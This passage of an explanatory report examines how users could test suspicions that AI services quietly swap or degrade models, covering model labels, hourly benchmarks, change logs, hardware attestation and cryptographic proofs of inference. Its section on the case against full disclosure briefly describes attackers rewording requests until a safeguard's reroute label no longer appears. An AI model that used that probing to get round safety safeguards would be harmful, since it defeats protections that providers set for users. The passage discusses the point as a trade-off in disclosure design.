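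| Belief | Information that would test it | Who offers it at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company swapped in a weaker model | The exact model and effort level on each answer | Many APIs name the model; ChatGPT's labels are broader |
| Answers get worse at busy times | Scores on the same questions for each hour, with traffic figures | Apparently not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google |
| The company changed the product | A dated log of changes to hidden instructions, tools and default settings | OpenAI in part; Anthropic for the Claude app's hidden instructions |
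| The model has declined since launch | Ratings of fixed older models or saved answers, collected alongside current ratings | Apparently no provider; Chatbot Arena's votes allow it up to August 2024 |
| A different answer means a different model | Several answers to one prompt, side by side | Users can usually produce them by asking again |

### The model's name on each answer

A user who suspects that the model was swapped needs to know which model answered and at what effort level. Programmers can often find out, because API responses usually include a model name and Codex displays a notice when it reroutes a request.

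The ChatGPT app gives users a vaguer label. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI introduced "GPT-6" in the app's chat tab. The label refers to GPT-6 Sol for most paying subscribers, GPT-6 Luna for free and Go users, and GPT-6 Astra for the Pro reasoning option. Two friends who compare "GPT-6" may be comparing different models, and the one who gets worse answers may suspect a downgrade.

Usage limits also cause model switches. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that after someone reaches a limit on reasoning, ChatGPT "may continue with another available model". In March 2026, the fallback for paying users was GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI left out of the model menu. People tend to reach limits after hours of heavy use, so without a label on the answer, they could easily think OpenAI had secretly swapped models because demand was high.

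OpenAI began switching Codex requests to another model before it had notifications to tell users. It was still planning to add them after it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, according to a company statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. API customers whose access it revoked would get an error instead of another model's answer. The notification is generic so that it can cover future uses "including capacity planning", according to *Feat: add model reroute notification*. This is not evidence that OpenAI reroutes requests to save capacity, but it could use the same notification to tell users if it ever does.

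A label can also be wrong. One ChatGPT user who had selected GPT-4o kept getting answers marked "GPT-5 used". The user reasoned in *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* that either OpenAI had substituted the model or the label was wrong, but had no way to find out which.

Questioning a model is a poor substitute for a label that identifies it. In *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports asking three Claude options for the latest date in their training data. All three answered April 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's own tool answered January 2025. The user also reports that the Claude in Antigravity said it did not know the result of the 2024 American election, then gave the exact electoral vote count in the same reply. Antigravity could have been running a different model from the one selected, but different hidden instructions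 or an ordinary mistake could also explain these answers.

### Scores by the hour

To test the belief that quality drops under heavy load, a provider would have to ask its own service the same questions around the clock and publish the scores by hour. Status pages mostly list outages and errors, and occasionally a known drop in quality, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5.5 in May 2026.

The test would be cheap for a large company. Suppose it asks the model 100 questions an hour for four weeks, and the model gets 80% right. The weekday peak hours that Anthropic named in March 2026 would yield 12,000 answers, and the remaining hours 55,200. The company would then have an 80% chance of detecting a peak-hour drop in accuracy of about 1.1 percentage points. Traffic figures would help to separate the effect of load from the effect of time of day, since load is lower during office hours on public holidays.

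The company should publish averages over several weeks, because an hourly chart would mislead people. If each hour's score is based on 100 questions, chance alone typically moves it by four points, so a suspicious reader would find a bad hour every day.

Outsiders can run such tests too, but somebody has to pay for them. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

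### A log of changes to the product

OpenAI keeps dated release notes, but they have gaps. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini because its monitoring tools had detected more flagged content. The company had deployed that version less than a week earlier, and its model notes contain no separate entry for the deployment. A user who noticed the change and checked those notes could not have found an explanation until OpenAI announced the withdrawal.

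Other entries give little more than a date. In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to "improve response style and quality", but gave no test results and named no tasks that might get worse. A more useful entry would name the affected products and users and report results on hard tasks separately from the average.

Anthropic publishes the hidden instructions for its Claude app. After the Claude Code faults of 2026, it opened an X account, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions, and promised to post the same updates on GitHub. It also said it would gradually introduce any change that might make Claude less intelligent.

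A log of changes can even help users find bugs, because it can list the change that contains a bug before anyone knows the bug is there. Suppose Anthropic had announced on 26 March that Claude Code would now clear old reasoning once from any session resumed after an hour. A programmer whose Claude became forgetful after lunch would have known to suspect that change.

### Saved answers and second attempts

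Complaints that an AI service has got worse reflect both changes in the service and changes in how users judge it. Chen and colleagues recommend that rating sites keep some unchanged models in circulation and use those models' ratings to correct for judges who become harsher. Because unchanged models still receive new questions, they suggest using saved pairs of questions and answers as a stricter standard.

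A provider could do this with its own product. Suppose raters accept 85% of its answers at launch. Six months later, it mixes 500 of those saved answers with 500 new answers to the same questions, and raters judge them without knowing which are which:

| Saved answers accepted | New answers accepted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 77% | The service got worse |
| 77% | 77% | The judges became harsher |
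| 77% | 69% | Both |

Chen and colleagues would also publish the uncorrected ratings. If people now need more from a chatbot, one that hasn't changed does serve them less well.

Users who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database need to see several answers to the same question. In 2023, Google's Bard (now Gemini) offered alternative drafts. Now users mostly have to press a retry button or open another chat. They tend to do this after a bad answer, when a second answer is most likely to look like a correction. If each answer has an 80% chance of being right, three answers side by side will include at least one wrong one 49% of the time, so users would soon see that a model can fail without having changed. They might also learn to trust any answer that all three drafts agree on, which would be a mistake if the model is consistently wrong.

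A provider could instead let customers switch off the variation. If a snapshot always gave the same answer to the same prompt, customers could tell from a single altered word that something had changed. Companies that host open models can offer this with SGLang's deterministic setting. Google and Anthropic, by contrast, have removed the temperature control from some recent models.

### What users can check for themselves

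The company writes the labels, the logs and the scores, so users have to take most of them on trust. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of the security of AI services. Only seven dealt with what they call service integrity, which requires a correct bill and, for every request $x$,

$$D(S(x),M^*(x))\le\epsilon$$

Here $S(x)$ is the range of answers the service gives, with their probabilities, and $M^*(x)$ is the same for the model the customer paid for. $D$ measures the difference between them, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. Of the 50 protective methods in the review, only one, a statistical comparison of answers, lets a customer check whether the difference is within this limit without the provider's help. For a closed model such as GPT-6, the customer can only compare the service's answers with its own past answers. Zhou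 and colleagues also examined seven groups of standards and laws, none of which covers service integrity from the customer's side.

A provider could sign a record of each request and answer so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. *AEX* (2026) describes a way to add such signatures to existing APIs, and Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a standard format that includes the model's identity. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a signed receipt comes from the party the customer suspects. That objection is good if the customer suspects OpenAI, but much weaker if the customer suspects a reseller, because a reseller that served a cheap model as GPT-5 could not produce OpenAI's signature for the answer. Such fraud could affect research as well as private customers, since *AEX* cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services in 187 papers.

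*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) argues that trusted hardware is a better way than text-based audits to establish which model is running. The processor isolates a program from the company that operates the machine. When the program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer compares this fingerprint with the expected one before sending a prompt, a check known as attestation.

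The slowdown from confidential computing depends on the chip, the software and what is measured. On Nvidia's H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that a server produced 4–8% fewer tokens per second, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that users waited about 21–30% longer. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a performance loss of about 1–3% in well-configured systems and 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and their figures exclude the overhead of attestation and of starting the machines.

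Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services on such hardware, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, but they do so to protect users' data. Checking the model is harder, because outsiders need to know what the fingerprint should be. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* quotes a Google document that says the company's system compares the fingerprint with "internal reference values". Cohere offers customers more, according to its *Remote Attestation*, because they can check the code of one encrypted service before sending it any data.

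Even a successful check may prove less than it seems to. Phala, which runs a gateway to such services, warns that verifying a router is not the same as verifying the model behind it. In *Is private inference real yet?* (May 2026), amiller gave several services the lowest grade. The operator of one could still log in to its machines remotely, and the customer could not rule this out with any check.

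A cryptographic proof needs no trusted chip. The provider publishes a commitment (a sealed fingerprint of its weights, hidden instructions and sampling rule) and later proves that an answer came from these components without revealing them. The proof takes a great deal of computing. *Sable* (2026) reports that earlier systems could prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights in just under fifteen minutes.

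Song's system saves work by checking random samples of the computation. If a share $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong, the chance that all $k$ samples miss it is

$$(1-\sigma)^k$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $k=105$, this is $2^{-105}$, so a cheat would have almost no chance even after $2^{64}$ attempts. But at that setting, a provider could skip just under half the work on every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 691 samples and about 6.6 times the work. Even with weaker guarantees, one proof took 450 seconds of processing on a graphics chip for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

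Faster methods are appearing. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) covers many requests with one proof, which works because proving time depends mainly on model size. Doubling a text from 8 tokens to 16 raised the proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds but gives statistical evidence instead of a full proof.

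A provider would need to prove only a random sample of its answers. Suppose it sealed a record of each answer, and an outsider then chose 44 at random for proof. If the provider had swapped the model on 10% of requests, it would have a 99% chance of getting caught.

Even a perfect proof of this kind would have cleared Anthropic during the Claude Code episode of 2026, because it covers only the model and its serving system, and the fault was in the app that writes the requests.

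### Whether more information helps

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) tested how explanation affected trust among 103 students who graded each other's work in an online course. Some saw only their final grade, some also read a short explanation of how an algorithm had adjusted it, and the rest got both the explanation and the raw grades. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they got the explanation without the raw grades. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three groups.

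The experiment was small and did not involve chatbots, but it suggests that explanations matter most to disappointed users and that a few sentences can work better than a page of data. However, it measured trust rather than understanding, and an explanation that made people content with a service that had got worse would be a failure.

In *Progressive Disclosure* (2019), Springer and Whittaker found that people expected a more transparent system to perform better, then changed their minds after using it. The extra feedback seemed to distract them and undermine the simple rules they had formed about how the system worked. Explanations can also replace one folk theory with several others, as happened when Facebook users learned that a filter chose which posts they saw.

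Researchers could test on AI services whether showing users the model's name helps them tell real model switches from imagined ones. They could switch models on some answers, with every user's consent, and show the name to only half of the users.

Frequent release notes may lead users to suspect that an update caused a bad answer. In October 2026, the ChatGPT release notes had entries for 14 different days. On 20 of the month's 31 days, a user who got a bad answer could have found an entry from that day or the day before. Only four of the 14 dates included a new or updated model. The entries for the other dates covered changes such as payments in Vietnam and locked chats. A separate list of changes that can affect answers would make users less likely to blame an unrelated update.

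A notice may change users' behavior very little. Most Claude Code users stayed on medium effort despite Anthropic's dialog box and later reminders, though some had presumably read the notices and preferred faster answers, and Anthropic had no comparison group that saw no notices. Defaults can have a much larger effect. Few free ChatGPT users had selected a reasoning model themselves before ChatGPT's router began choosing reasoning models for them.

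A programmer who reads "medium effort" in a notice can't tell what they are giving up. If the notice listed the failure rate on hard tasks at each setting, the programmer would have a reason to change the setting.

### The case against full disclosure

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. If a label shows that a safeguard has switched a request to a weaker model, an attacker can reword the request until the label no longer shows a switch. Suppose each wording has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguard. An attacker who tries 20 wordings has an 88% chance that at least one will work, and the label shows which one did.

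Companies have defences other than secrecy. If the company restricts an account after three flagged requests, the attacker's chance falls to 27%, unless they keep opening new accounts. OpenAI already restricts Codex accounts after repeated flags. OpenAI and Anthropic now disclose many of these switches, so they evidently consider the risk acceptable. They can also reveal that a safeguard acted without revealing what triggered it.

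Token probabilities are riskier to publish. They let outsiders detect changes very cheaply, but Chauvin and colleagues note that researchers have also used them to extract details of a closed model's design. A company could give them only to an independent auditor, who would publish the dates of any changes.

Users need to know what day something changed and how it affected the results. They rarely need details such as a company's routing rules or the precision at which it stores its models, which rivals would also like to know. In Song's design, the public commitment changes when the provider updates the model, while the weights and hidden instructions stay secret.

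A change log is useful even though most people ignore release notes, because one programmer who finds a change can explain it to thousands, as Willison did after noticing that Google had redirected a dated Gemini model. For everyone else, a label on the answer is more useful than a page they would have to look up.

A precise disclosure also makes it easier for customers to hold the company accountable. If answers labelled "high effort" turned out to have used medium effort, a subscriber could point to a specific false statement, which would be a much stronger basis for a complaint than a general assurance such as "We never intentionally degrade our models".
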